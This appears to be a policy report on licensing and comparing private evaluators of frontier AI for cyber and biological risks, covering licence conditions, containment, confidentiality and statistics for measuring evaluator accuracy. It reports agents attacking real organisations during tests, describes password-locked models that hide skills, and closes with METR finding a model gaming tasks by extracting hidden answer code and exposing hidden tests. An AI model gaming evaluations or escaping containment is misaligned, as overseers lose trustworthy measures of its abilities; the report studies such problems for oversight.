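Since the 1990s, FDA has let accredited private reviewers recommend decisions on lower-risk medical devices. Devices that sustain life or carry the highest risks are not eligible.

The law bars a reviewing organisation from belonging to the government or to a device manufacturer, and from designing, making or selling devices. The organisation must work only within its competence, keep manufacturers' information confidential and guard against financial conflicts of interest. FDA trains the reviewers, audits them on site and can withdraw their accreditation. It also receives the reviewer's full report with each application and may ask for more evidence before deciding.

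The main difficulty has been that FDA staff repeated much of the private reviewers' analysis. In response, the agency set a goal of ending routine re-review in its 2017 agreement with the device industry. Private review adds cost and saves little time if FDA then repeats all of it, and most manufacturers have preferred to apply directly to the agency. But FDA needs to repeat some of the work to have an independent way to catch poor reviews. Checking a sample is a possible compromise, though it works only if the agency knows which reviewers are reliable.

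A related programme let accredited organisations inspect device factories. GAO reported in 2007 that they had completed only two independent inspections in more than two and a half years. Participation was voluntary, and manufacturers had to pay for an inspection that might find violations. AI developers would have a similar reason to avoid a voluntary biological evaluation.

The comparison with AI is also limited because device reviewers mostly decide whether a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The most advanced AI models are worth testing because they may differ from anything on sale. Device reviewers also read evidence supplied by the manufacturer, while AI evaluators have to produce the evidence themselves.

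In that respect, private evaluators resemble the laboratories that manufacturers hire to test devices. FDA warned in February 2024 that some of these laboratories had submitted fabricated data or copied results from other devices. It later refused to accept studies from two laboratories in China. Copied results are hard to detect in a single application but much easier to detect across the thousands that an agency holds. A supervisor that kept the full records of every biological evaluation could check for copying in the same way, for example by looking for identical answers in tests of different models.

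FDA now also has a scheme for accrediting device-testing laboratories, which checks their competence in advance. It covers established tests with published standards, and few of those exist for evaluating the biological risks of AI.

### Results that are dangerous to share

A cybersecurity evaluator that finds a flaw can tell the vendor, wait for a fix and then publish. There is no equivalent fix for a dangerous biological answer, because the human body can't be patched like software. An evaluation record that contains a correct method for making a pathogen more harmful therefore stays dangerous for as long as it exists.

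The test questions, expert comments and scores from an evaluation can pose a risk, as can the model's answers. The questions may reveal which steps experts consider hardest, and a specialist's comments may correct the model's mistakes. A score can help an attacker choose a model, which is a particular problem when anyone can download the model's weights, since the developer cannot recall the copies.

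Researchers faced this problem in late 2011, when a federal advisory board managed by NIH recommended that two journals omit key details from papers on the transmissibility of bird flu in mammals. The government had no workable way to give the full papers only to those who needed them. In 2012 the board reversed its recommendation after reviewing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full.

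Evaluators and developers currently decide case by case what to publish. Active Site had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks of publishing its trial and authorise publication. Two funders were represented on the board, one of them the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on what the company redacts. A developer has good reasons to remove hazardous details, but it could also remove embarrassing ones, and the public cannot tell which it has done.

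A supervising agency could settle this by comparing the evaluator's full record with the public version and confirming that each redaction removed hazardous information rather than evidence of a weakness in the test. The public version could still include the model's exact version, the type of test, the number of attempts or participants, the score with its margin of error, and the agency's decision. Hong and colleagues published most of this for their trial and described its limits in detail.

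The agency would need a legal basis for withholding the rest. The select agent law protects records that show which laboratory holds which pathogen, but it has no provision for AI evaluations. The Freedom of Information Act exempts classified information and confidential business information, which would cover some test records but perhaps not all. The health secretary has been able to classify information up to the Secret level since 2001. But classifying every biological result would shut out evaluators without clearances and many of the academic virologists best able to find mistakes.

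A narrow exemption for hazardous biological details would be more useful than routine classification. Vetted specialists could then read the records in a secure room without a full security clearance. Marshall and colleagues suggest graded access to the models themselves, in which verified researchers could ask about dual-use work but would need much stricter vetting for the most hazardous topics. The same grades could determine who may read the test results.

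## Minimum requirements for a licensed evaluator

Before a supervising agency writes licence conditions, it has to decide which tests private evaluators may run. A hacking puzzle and a test built on the NSA's secret attack methods are both cyber evaluations, but they need different staff and facilities.

### Which tests to license out

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all of them American, in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and telecommunications. Public bodies did more of the auditing where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risk was uncertain, a company's claims were expensive to check, or the evidence was sensitive. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials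 judge only the auditors.

Stein and colleagues' recommendation for AI depends on how deeply the tester looks into the model. A black-box test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, a white-box test examines its internal workings, and a grey-box test falls somewhere between. They would leave standard benchmarks and most audits of a developer's management and security to a supervised private market, but they want public bodies directly involved in grey- and white-box tests for critical risks.

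Applied strictly, this would leave private evaluators with the least informative tests. Stein and colleagues group tests that give a model extensive extra tools with grey- and white-box tests, and AISI's cyber ranges depend on such tools. The government also lacks the staff to do so much of the testing itself. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States could need hundreds of people. They get a rough figure of 100 to 200 by scaling the FDA's medical device staff to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, and a rough figure of 600 to 900 by scaling aviation's. Even 100 people at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year, twice what CAISI receives.

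The case studies describe how governments divided the work, but do not measure whether auditors caught more faults as a result. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit the industry's conditions. Aviation is an awkward example because oversight of Boeing was weak before the 737 MAX crashes.

The sensitivity of the material is a more practical dividing line than the depth of access. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, considers sensitivity alongside what expertise a test needs, how urgent it is, how much harm it is meant to prevent, how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, and whether an outsider could tell if it worked. The paper is about who should write a test, but most of these criteria also apply to running one. Different organizations can also do the two jobs. For example, the NSA could write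 a hacking challenge and have a cleared private evaluator run it.

A simulated company network like AISI's 32-step range is a good candidate for licensing. Its steps are familiar to professional penetration testers. The evaluator needs access to the model without its filters, but does not need the weights. Most importantly, the agency can check the score, because software can log every command the model issues.

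A laboratory trial like Active Site's is harder to license. The trial uses harmless organisms and public information, so secrecy is not an obstacle. But while Thurnherr and colleagues assume that such uplift studies are fairly cheap to develop, running them is a separate expense. Active Site's trial took eight weeks and was still too small. The agency also cannot replay a trial. If staff coached one group or threw away bad samples, the records might not show it. Private evaluators can still run these trials, but the agency should approve the plan and the statistical analysis in advance and watch some of the sessions.

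Thurnherr and colleagues argue that government institutes should develop tests of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons in-house, because these tests may need classified information and deep access to the model. The same reasoning applies to cyber tests that use secret methods and to any test whose questions would help someone make a more dangerous pathogen. Government staff should run these tests too, with help from outside specialists who have security clearances.

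### Hadfield and Clark's licence for bioweapons testing

Hadfield and Clark sketch how licensing could begin before anyone has agreed on standards, using red-teaming for biological weapons as an example. The government first announces when it expects to license red-teaming companies and the date by which developers must have a paid contract with one. This requirement applies to both open-weight and closed models. Announcing the dates early gives nonprofits and investors a reason to expand before there are any customers.

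A group of experts then judges applicants against one broad principle: the evaluator's work must justify "high confidence" that the model is "not vulnerable" to "state-of-the-art" attempts to make it help non-state actors produce certain toxins. The experts decide what those three phrases mean. They give early guidance, rule on the first applications and reassess licence holders, perhaps frequently at first. Over time they add more detailed requirements or specific metrics.

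Starting with a principle is sensible because the methods change every few months, but this one has two faults. It mentions only toxins, although the CDC categories it cites also include smallpox and plague, which can spread from person to person. More seriously, it describes a safe model when it should describe an accurate evaluator. AISI has found jailbreaks that work even on the best-defended systems, so an honest evaluator might never be able to report that a model is "not vulnerable". An agency that applied the principle literally would favour evaluators that pass models. A better principle would require high confidence that the evaluator's finding is correct, whether the model passes or fails.

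An applicant could demonstrate some of this with documents. It could submit the complete records of two or three past evaluations, including the prompts, the budgets, the failed attempts and anything it later found it had missed. It could also test an older model that others have already studied and explain any differences from their results. A biological evaluator could add a trial plan with a sample-size calculation. An applicant would submit its best work, so the agency would also need proficiency tests.

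The experts could turn one part of "high confidence" into a number fairly quickly. Suppose a model fails all of n independent attempts at a task. At 95 percent confidence, the highest success rate that is still plausible is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten failures with no successes are consistent with a success rate of up to 26 percent. To bring that limit below 1 percent, the evaluator needs 299 failures with no successes. At about $85 an attempt, as on AISI's range, the model fees would be about $25,000, a small sum for a developer of advanced models. However, the formula accounts only for chance. If the evaluator gave the model poor tools, 299 failures would show only that the model fails with poor tools, so the experts would still have to judge the elicitation.

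This gives the group a lot of discretion, in a field so small that many members will know the applicants or have worked for them. Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), in the version a House committee proposed in February, partly addresses this problem. It would license "independent verification organizations" for AI, with help from an advisory council. The council's citizen members could not work for an AI company or own shares in one, and would have to wait a year before joining an AI company or a licensed organisation. They would also be unpaid, which would make it hard to attract people who could earn a lot in the industry. A federal group should pay its members and publish reasons for each recommendation, so that later applicants can see how it has interpreted the vague terms. Officials should make the final decision.

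### Exact rules and broad goals

Hadfield and Clark's principle sets a goal and leaves the method to the applicant. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, compares this approach with detailed rules. Detailed rules are easier to follow and enforce, but can lead companies to comply without thinking about security. Goals suit varied companies and changing technology, but the overseer needs enough skilled people to judge each company's plan. The study could not establish which approach gives better security, because little data on the results is public.

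CISA has some experience judging private companies' plans against set goals, though not in AI. It regulated high-risk chemical facilities under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards until the programme's legal authority expired in 2023. The programme set 18 goals, such as deterring theft, and each facility had to write a security plan for review. It also shows that rules can become outdated. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2020 government review which found that the programme's cybersecurity guidance had not been updated in more than a decade.

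An evaluator's licence needs both exact rules and broader goals. Rules on network access, record keeping and conflicts of interest can be exact, because they change slowly and an inspector can check them. Elicitation methods change with each generation of models, so exact instructions would soon produce weak tests. The licence should instead set a goal for elicitation and require the evaluator to justify its method.

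### Competence

An evaluator can have good credentials and still pass systems that should fail. The payment card industry uses outside scans to check businesses' networks for weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some scanners did not consistently detect known flaws, so businesses with serious security problems sometimes received certificates. An agency that checked only an AI evaluator's qualifications could likewise license one whose tests miss serious risks.

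Cyber and biological evaluators both need staff skilled in elicitation. A cyber evaluator also needs staff who have broken into well-defended systems and someone who can build a realistic network. A biological evaluator needs microbiologists with laboratory experience and, if it runs trials, a statistician and a biosafety officer. Stein and colleagues estimate that some tests could need up to a dozen auditors to gather evidence on a single threat, so a firm of five people should not get a licence for its whole field. Virginia's bill handles this well by letting the state license applicants only for the risks they have an adequate plan to assess. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar system, with tiers of accreditation and endorsements for specialists.

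The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which covers the security of defence contractors, shows why independent checks are needed. The Pentagon at first let contractors attest to their own compliance. A 2019 audit of a sample of contractors found that they did not consistently apply the required controls and sometimes lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. Many contractors must now pass an assessment by an approved private organisation.

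Under the CMMC rules, at least two certified assessors carry out the assessment, and another who was not on the team checks its quality. Licensing rules for AI evaluators could easily include the same quality check. A reviewer who has not spent weeks testing the model is more likely to notice that the team never tried an obvious tool.

### Independence

Independence rules are meant to stop a capable evaluator from finding a problem and then playing it down. CMMC assessors may not assess a company they have helped prepare for an assessment in the previous three years. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the new rules for assessors in the federal cloud programme, is looser and allows an assessor to advise the company it is assessing on improving its security, unless the advice is likely to compromise the assessment.

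Letting an evaluator advise on fixes is reasonable for ordinary cloud software, since a quick repair benefits everyone. It is riskier for AI safeguards, because a developer could use the advice to block only the prompts the evaluator used and leave the underlying weakness in place. An AI evaluator should describe the weaknesses it finds but should not sell the developer help with fixing them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial relationships, and that people observe a waiting period before moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Virginia's bill goes further by requiring applicants to demonstrate "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", but it leaves the details to later regulations. A strict reading could exclude some of the most experienced candidates. METR's founder, for example, used to work at OpenAI.

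A rule limited to particular relationships would do less damage. It could bar people from testing the models of any company that recently employed them or in which they own shares. Former employees of one developer could still test another's models, though the agency would have to watch for grudges and for loyalty to a competitor. Evaluators would still depend on developers' fees unless someone else paid them.

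### Access and time

A licence binds only the evaluator, so if a developer provides a restricted version of its model four days before release, no licence condition can require the developer to give fuller or earlier access. Congress would have to impose that duty by statute.

The licence can forbid the evaluator to give a verdict without enough evidence. Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence to judge a company's accounts say so in a "disclaimer of opinion". An AI evaluator should do the same, and the agency should treat the disclaimer as an unfinished test, so that a developer cannot avoid a bad result by withholding evidence.

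The access an evaluator needs depends partly on how the developer will release the model. If the model will stay on the developer's servers, the evaluator needs the version that will go on sale, with the filters off for capability tests and on for safeguard tests. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that if the developer plans to publish the weights, evaluators also need to be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), because malicious users will be able to do the same. They add that it may be wise to test some closed models this way too, in case the weights leak.

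The assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues could provide a common scale for reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend level one, the best current practice, as the starting point for advanced models generally, and level two as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level two, auditors see more non-public information and accept less of what the company tells them without checking it. But the scale is designed for audits of whole companies, whereas sector evaluators test particular abilities. A cyber evaluator might have excellent access to one model and know nothing about a stronger one that the developer uses internally. Its report should therefore state what access it had to the model it tested, even if it also gives a level.

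A rushed evaluator will also miss things. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 are probably enough for cyber ranges and written biology tests if the developer delivers a nearly final model on the first day, but they are far too short for a laboratory trial. A biological licence should treat trials separately and let the evaluator run them on models that are already on sale.

Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. For example, if an evaluator tested a model that could not browse the internet, the finding would lapse when the developer gave the model a browser.

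### Security, clearances and containment

An evaluator also has to protect its models and records from theft. Under the Pentagon's CMMC programme, government staff assess an organisation's own security before it can assess contractors. CISA could do the same for cyber and biological evaluators, since both store models and test records on computers. The Pentagon also checks whether foreign owners could influence an assessment organisation, and a licence for testing unreleased models should include that check too.

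Stein and colleagues suggest requiring security clearances for grey- and white-box audits of highly capable models. In biology this would exclude many academic virologists, some of them foreign citizens who would struggle to get a clearance. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that much biological testing, such as measuring how well a model helps someone fix a failed experiment, needs no classified information.

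Clearances are more useful to a cyber evaluator, because the government's cyber threshold and some of its information about attackers are secret. Two or three cleared staff could receive warnings and discuss results with the NSA while their colleagues ran the tests.

Containment rules should be exact, since agents in several 2026 evaluations attacked real organisations. The test machines should have no internet access unless the agency has approved a reason for it, and software should block any traffic to systems outside the test. Someone with authority to stop the test should be on duty throughout.

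FedRAMP's rules are a good guide to checking these arrangements. Assessors must examine the security measures themselves, including the code where appropriate, not just documents or screenshots, and must establish that the measures work. An inspector of AI evaluators should likewise try to reach the internet from a test machine.

A biological evaluator needs the same network rules, because an agent with a browser could order DNA from a commercial supplier. It also needs to follow ordinary laboratory safety practices and have a specialist review the sequence of anything the model designs before anyone makes it.

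### Dangerous findings and reports

For flaws in real software, the license mainly has to set deadlines for telling the vendor and CISA, so that the evaluator does not withhold a flaw or sell it. For dangerous biological findings, which nobody can patch, the license has to control who reads the record and where the evaluator stores it.

General record-keeping rules can be dangerous when applied to these evaluators. Virginia's bill would make licensed organisations keep all documentation of an assessment for ten years. A small biological evaluator might then have to guard usable instructions for a pathogen long after the grant for the work had run out. A government laboratory should take custody of the most dangerous records within a few months. The evaluator could keep the scores and a redacted copy of the records, which would be enough to answer most later questions about its work.

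Stein and colleagues also raise the concern that sensitive test results could end up in a model's training data. This could easily happen by accident, because evaluators often use AI models to grade long transcripts. If the grading model belongs to a developer, the evaluator sends that company its test questions and the answers. The licence should require either grading models that run on the evaluator's own machines or a contract under which the developer keeps none of the data.

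FedRAMP requires assessors to report failures and areas of dispute, but they give their summary to the cloud company to include in its application. The assessors must then check that the company has not altered it inappropriately. An AI evaluator should send its report to the agency and the developer at the same time. Brundage and colleagues would give the developer a structured opportunity to correct factual errors but not to influence the conclusions. The section on disputes is worth keeping, since the agency may learn more from an argument over whether the evaluator used the right tools than from the score.

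Virginia's bill includes a reporting duty that would suit sector regulators particularly well. An organisation must describe in its annual report any significant risk it noticed during its work, even one it isn't licensed to assess. Without this duty, a cyber evaluator that saw a model design a protein while solving a puzzle might not tell anyone. However, an annual report is much too late for urgent matters.

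The bill's rules for changing methods are less convincing. An organisation could change its approved plan by notifying the state, which would then have 180 days to object. Developers release new models every few months, so the organisation could assess a whole generation of models by a method that the state later rejected. A federal agency should approve changes to containment before they take effect. Evaluators should be able to improve elicitation without waiting for approval, provided that they report what they changed.

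### Insurance and liability

An evaluator can harm a developer by leaking its secrets or wrongly failing its model, and can harm others by passing a dangerous model or letting an agent escape from a test. Insurance helps ensure that victims are compensated, and it gives the insurer a reason to inspect the evaluator. It works best for limited losses, such as the cost of repairing another company's network. Insurers are unlikely to cover the full cost of a pandemic, so requiring such cover for a licence would probably leave no biological evaluators.

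Giving evaluators complete protection from lawsuits would go too far. Hadfield and Clark note that credit rating agencies were deliberately protected from liability for their errors before the 2008 financial crisis. Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower "safe harbor" for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that government institutes could take on some liability in the short term, because uncertainty about liability might push evaluators into exploitative contracts.

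The SAFETY Act of 2002 offers a compromise. Under the act, the Department of Homeland Security can approve anti-terrorism products and services, and their sellers must then carry a set amount of insurance. If a terrorist attack leads to claims against an approved seller, the seller's liability cannot exceed that amount. Congress could set a similar limit for licensed evaluators and deny it to any that broke the containment rules or concealed a finding.

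Some state proposals would give certified developers legal protection. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers certified by a private body a defence against claims for injury or property damage. This would strongly encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also make a lenient certifier more valuable to a careless developer. Virginia's bill contains no such defence and does not require developers to seek verification, so many would have little reason to seek it.

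The Virginia bill would also require the state to revoke an organisation's licence if a model it had verified caused the kind of material harm the organisation was supposed to prevent, although the state could let the organisation correct the problem first. This might work for common harms, but attacks with engineered pathogens are so rare that the rule would almost never apply, and when it did, it could punish an evaluator whose test had been sound. The bill's other grounds for revocation are fairer because they concern the organisation's own conduct, such as a misleading plan, failure to follow the plan, or a loss of independence.

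### Two draft licences

The draft below is illustrative. No agency has proposed it, and the numbers are starting points for discussion. It assumes that Congress has made testing compulsory and has required developers to provide the necessary access. These conditions would apply to both evaluators:

- The licence lasts two years and covers only the tests that it names.
- The evaluator bars staff from testing the models of any company that employed them in the past two years, or in which they own shares. It sells no other services to the developers it tests.
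- The evaluator discloses all its sources of income to the agency and publishes the largest ones.
- The evaluator agrees its test plan with the agency before it starts, and reports any departure from the plan.
- If the developer does not provide the required access and time, the evaluator issues a disclaimer and gives no verdict.
- A qualified person from outside the test team reviews every report before it leaves the building.
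- The agency and the developer receive the report on the same day. The developer has five working days to correct errors of fact, and the agency sees both versions.
- The evaluator tells the agency within 24 hours about any urgent danger, security breach or attempt by a model to leave the test environment.
- Agency inspectors may visit without notice, watch any test and copy any record.
- The agency may suspend the licence immediately for a failure of containment. For lesser faults it first sets a deadline for correction.

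The remaining conditions differ by field.

| Condition | Cyber evaluator | Biological evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed tests | Hacking tasks, simulated networks, flaws in real software, safeguards | Written and computer tasks, safeguards, novice trials with harmless organisms |
| Tests excluded | Anything that uses classified attack methods | Work with select agents, tests of how to make a pathogen worse |
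| Minimum team | Two elicitation specialists, two experienced attackers, one network engineer | Two elicitation specialists, two microbiologists, one biosafety officer, plus a statistician for trials |
| Model access | Release version with filters on and off, and fine-tuning if the weights will be public | The same, plus any biological software that the model can operate |
| Time before release | 20 working days | 20 working days, with trials on a separate schedule |
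| Minimum effort | 30 attempts at each simulated network, with a larger budget if scores are still rising | Two specialists working separately, and trials with an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of success |
| Clearances | At least two staff | None required for the licensed tests |
| Containment | No internet access without approval, automatic blocking, staff on duty | The same, plus specialist review before anyone makes a model's design |
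| Dangerous findings | Report to the vendor and CISA within two working days | Secure room only, with transfer to a government laboratory within 90 days |
| Insurance | Damage to outside networks, loss of developers' secrets | Laboratory injuries, loss of developers' secrets |

Thirty attempts at a network would cost about $2,550 in model fees at the earlier price. If all thirty failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, so the agency should ask for more attempts when a model is close to a threshold. The biological column has no equivalent number for expert red-teaming, because a specialist who questions a model for a week is not making independent attempts at a fixed task. The agency would have to read the transcripts and decide whether the two specialists had tried hard enough.

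### How high to set the floor

The draft cyber team of five would cost about $1 million a year at an assumed $200,000 each, not counting computers, secure premises or insurance. METR or Irregular could perhaps afford that, but a university group probably could not. Mitch and colleagues found that smaller health care providers similarly struggled to complete the risk assessments that federal privacy law requires.

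If very few evaluators qualify, developers will wait in a queue and press the agency for exemptions. When FedRAMP was slow to authorise cloud services, some federal agencies used services without authorisation. A shortage also weakens the agency's main threat, which is to revoke an evaluator's licence. If only one evaluator can test for biological risk, revoking its licence would stop the tests.

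Low requirements are no better, because developers would still pay for tests and wait for results, and the public would trust a certificate that meant very little. A weak evaluator with a federal licence may be worse than an unlicensed one, because fewer people will question its work.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to use federally funded research centres could ease the shortage in cybersecurity. The centres it names, which include parts of MITRE and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. They could meet demanding security conditions sooner than a start-up, and could take over if the agency had to suspend a private evaluator. The proposal covers only the cyber tests under Executive Order 14409, so the health agencies would need a different backup, perhaps the Energy Department's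 laboratories.

The Federation also wants published criteria for the order's "trusted partners", the organisations that receive early access to powerful models. NIST would write the criteria after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA, and would base them on what each partner does. Evaluators also need published criteria so that they can prepare. For example, a nonprofit can raise money for a secure room if it knows a year in advance that the licence will require one.

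The agency can make it easier to become an evaluator without lowering the standard. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend grants of money and computing power for academic researchers, and more public tools like Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. CISA could also lend approved evaluators a simulated network so they don't each have to build one. If there were still too few applicants, the agency could issue narrower licences. For example, a three-person firm that is good at jailbreaks could be licensed to test only safeguards. The containment and conflict-of-interest rules should stay the same for everyone, because an agent can escape from a small firm's computers as easily as from a large one's.

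## Comparing the performance of evaluators

Licence conditions can keep out evaluators that lack staff or equipment, but they cannot show which licensed evaluators miss risks. Hadfield and Clark would judge private regulators by results, but serious attacks are too rare to compare these evaluators that way. A careless evaluator could pass several dangerous models and go twenty years without anyone using one in a serious attack, while a careful evaluator could happen to test the one model that someone did use.

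Smaller cyberattacks are common enough to count, and CISA hears about some of them. But the number of attacks also depends on how well the victims defended themselves, and investigators often cannot tell which AI model an attacker used, if any.

The agency therefore has to measure whether an evaluator's findings are accurate, instead of measuring harm. Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar approach for drones with facial recognition, in which government testers would try to break into the drones' algorithms or data to check whether the private regulator's procedures kept them out. Hadfield and Clark also expect competing regulators to watch one another and expose any that cheat. This could work among AI evaluators, but only if at least two of them evaluate the same model.

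### False passes and false alarms

Besides false passes, an evaluator can raise false alarms, by failing a model that is below the risk threshold. The two error rates are:

false-pass rate = models above the threshold that it passed ÷ all models above the threshold that it tested

false-alarm rate = models below the threshold that it failed ÷ all models below the threshold that it tested

The agency needs both the false-pass rate and the false-alarm rate, because an evaluator that failed every model would have a false-pass rate of zero. Suppose 10 of the next 100 models are above the threshold. An evaluator with a false-pass rate of 10 percent and a false-alarm rate of 40 percent would let one dangerous model through and hold up 36 safe ones. An evaluator with a false-pass rate of 30 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would let three dangerous models through and hold up four or five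 safe ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a dangerous model could do and how much harm comes from delaying a safe one, so the agency should decide.

Some evaluations end without a verdict because the developer withheld access. Buck, who writes about third-party risk assessment on the forum LessWrong, points out that marking the developer down for this encourages disclosure, but the rating is then no longer the assessor's best guess about the risk. AI Lab Watch, which rates developers, at first rated Google's security poorly because the company had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff found the ratings less credible as a result. The agency can avoid this problem by counting unfinished evaluations separately, but it would have to watch for evaluators that decline to give a verdict on hard cases, since this would make their error rates look low.

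### Giving one model to several evaluators

The most direct way to compare evaluators is a joint test. The agency obtains one fixed version of a model and gives every evaluator the same access and the same number of days to test it. The evaluators may not talk to one another. Each reports what it got the model to do and hands over the logs. The agency then reruns the most serious successes to confirm them.

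When evaluators disagree about whether a model can perform a task, one confirmed success shows that it can. If one evaluator's logs show the model breaking into a simulated network by legitimate means, three others who reported that it could not were wrong. Failures don't prove that the model lacks the ability, because another evaluator might still succeed. The agency can therefore use the highest confirmed result as its best estimate of the model's ability and measure how far short of it each evaluator fell.

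A joint test cannot reveal an ability that every evaluator missed. Four teams using the same free software with the same default tools could easily agree and all be wrong. The overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much remains. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If one evaluator finds A ways past a model's safeguards, another finds B, and they have C in common, the estimated total is

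N = A × B ÷ C

If one evaluator finds 30 holes and the other finds 20, with 15 in common, the estimated total is 40 (30 × 20 ÷ 15). Together they have found 35, so about five remain. This estimate assumes that the evaluators searched independently and that every hole was equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher.

### Models with known abilities

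In a joint test, the agency does not know the right answer in advance. It can avoid this problem by testing evaluators on models it already understands, some of which could be older models that many teams have studied for years. Even for these, "below the threshold" means only that nobody has yet got them to perform above it.

The agency could be more certain of what a model can do if it had trained the model itself. It could teach an open-weight model a harmless skill, such as operating an invented control system, and train it to hide the skill unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers have built such "password-locked" models to study elicitation. The agency would mix these models with similar ones that never learned the skill, then count how often each evaluator found a hidden skill and how often it reported one that did not exist.

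Testing evaluators on models whose abilities the agency is confident it knows is the only method that measures both how often they miss a dangerous ability and how often they report one that is absent. It cannot show how an evaluator would perform on models more capable than any the agency understands, which are the ones that matter most. A skill the agency has hidden on purpose may also be easier or harder to find than one that is difficult to draw out for ordinary reasons. An evaluator that realises it is being tested may work harder than usual.

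### Back-checks of finished work

Back-checks measure the quality of evaluators' ordinary work. The agency picks a random share of completed evaluations, and a second team repeats them on the same version of the model, without knowing the first result and preferably with a larger budget. The agency then counts how often the second team reverses the verdict. An experiment with pollution auditors in India used the same technique. The agency may also recheck evaluations that look suspicious, but it should leave those out of the error rates because they would overstate how often every evaluator is wrong.

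Back-checks find few false passes because most models that pass are below the threshold. If 5 percent of an evaluator's passes are false, ten random back-checks have only a 40 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The second team would also have to notice the error, which it may not do if it uses the same methods as the first.

The agency would need a legal right to a saved, unchanged copy of every model tested, because developers change and withdraw versions. It could usually check only the records and samples from a laboratory trial, because repeating the trial would take too long.

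### Forecasts scored against later findings

An evaluator could also attach forecasts to its report. For example, it might give a 20 percent probability that another team will get the model to complete a certain cyber range within six months. When the deadline passes, the agency calculates the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the other team succeeds, a forecast of 20 percent scores 0.64 and a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

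Forecasts show whether an evaluator knows the limits of its own work. An evaluator that reports that a model failed, but gives a 40 percent chance that someone else will succeed, is telling the agency that its own test may have missed something the model can do. Forecasts are also useful in biology, where both superforecasters and experts overestimated how many novices would succeed in the Active Site trial.

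The questions used to compare evaluators should have uncertain outcomes. If an event happens in only one case in 50, an evaluator that always answers 2 percent will get a Brier score of about 0.02, where 0 is perfect, without knowing anything about the models. Forecasts about catastrophes are therefore useless for comparing evaluators. The method also misses any danger that nobody looks for later, or that an attacker discovers and keeps secret.

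### How many cases a ranking needs

Suppose the agency has 20 models that it knows are above the threshold. Evaluator A identifies 18 of them and evaluator B identifies 14, so their false-pass rates are 10 and 30 percent. With only 20 models, luck could account for the difference.

The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for a true rate, and works reasonably well with small samples. For an observed rate p̂ in n cases it is

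[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. A's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent, and B's from about 48 to 85 percent. Fisher's exact test asks how often a gap at least this large would appear if the two evaluators were equally good. The answer is about 24 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.24), so the agency has not established that A is better.

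Fisher's test treats the two sets of results as separate samples. If both evaluators tested the same 20 models, the agency can instead compare them using only the models on which they disagreed. In the best case for A, it found everything B found and four more. Even then, two equally good evaluators that disagreed on four models would split 4 to 0 in either direction one time in eight (p = 0.125). An agency using separate samples would need about 62 models per evaluator, by the standard formula, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between 90 and 70 percent.

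Proving that an evaluator is very good also takes many cases. To show with 95 percent confidence that its false-pass rate is below 5 percent, an evaluator must get 59 cases right in a row, by the same formula that gave 299 failed attempts for a 1 percent limit. If it makes one mistake, it needs 93 cases in total. At twelve cases a year, an evaluator that made no mistakes would need about five years to reach 59, and by then it would probably have replaced both its staff and its methods.

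Giving each evaluator more tasks on the same models helps less than it seems to. An evaluator with a poor set of tools will do badly on every task with a given model, so the results are not independent. If there are n results in all, m for each model, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same model, the number of independent cases they are worth is roughly

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Twenty models with ten tasks each give 200 results. With a correlation of 0.3, they are worth only 54.

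A small test is much better at finding bad evaluators than at ranking the others. Suppose the agency gives each evaluator twelve models above the threshold every year, mixed with some below it, and investigates any evaluator that wrongly passes two or more. An evaluator whose true rate of false passes is 30 percent would be investigated in about nine years out of ten, and one whose rate is 5 percent in about one year out of eight. The agency should therefore use its test models to decide which evaluators to investigate, and should not publish a ranking of the rest.

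### Three time horizons for one model

Even with many cases, two competent evaluators can get different results because they are measuring slightly different things. METR (2026) found this within a single evaluation, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard agent. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it included code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

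| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

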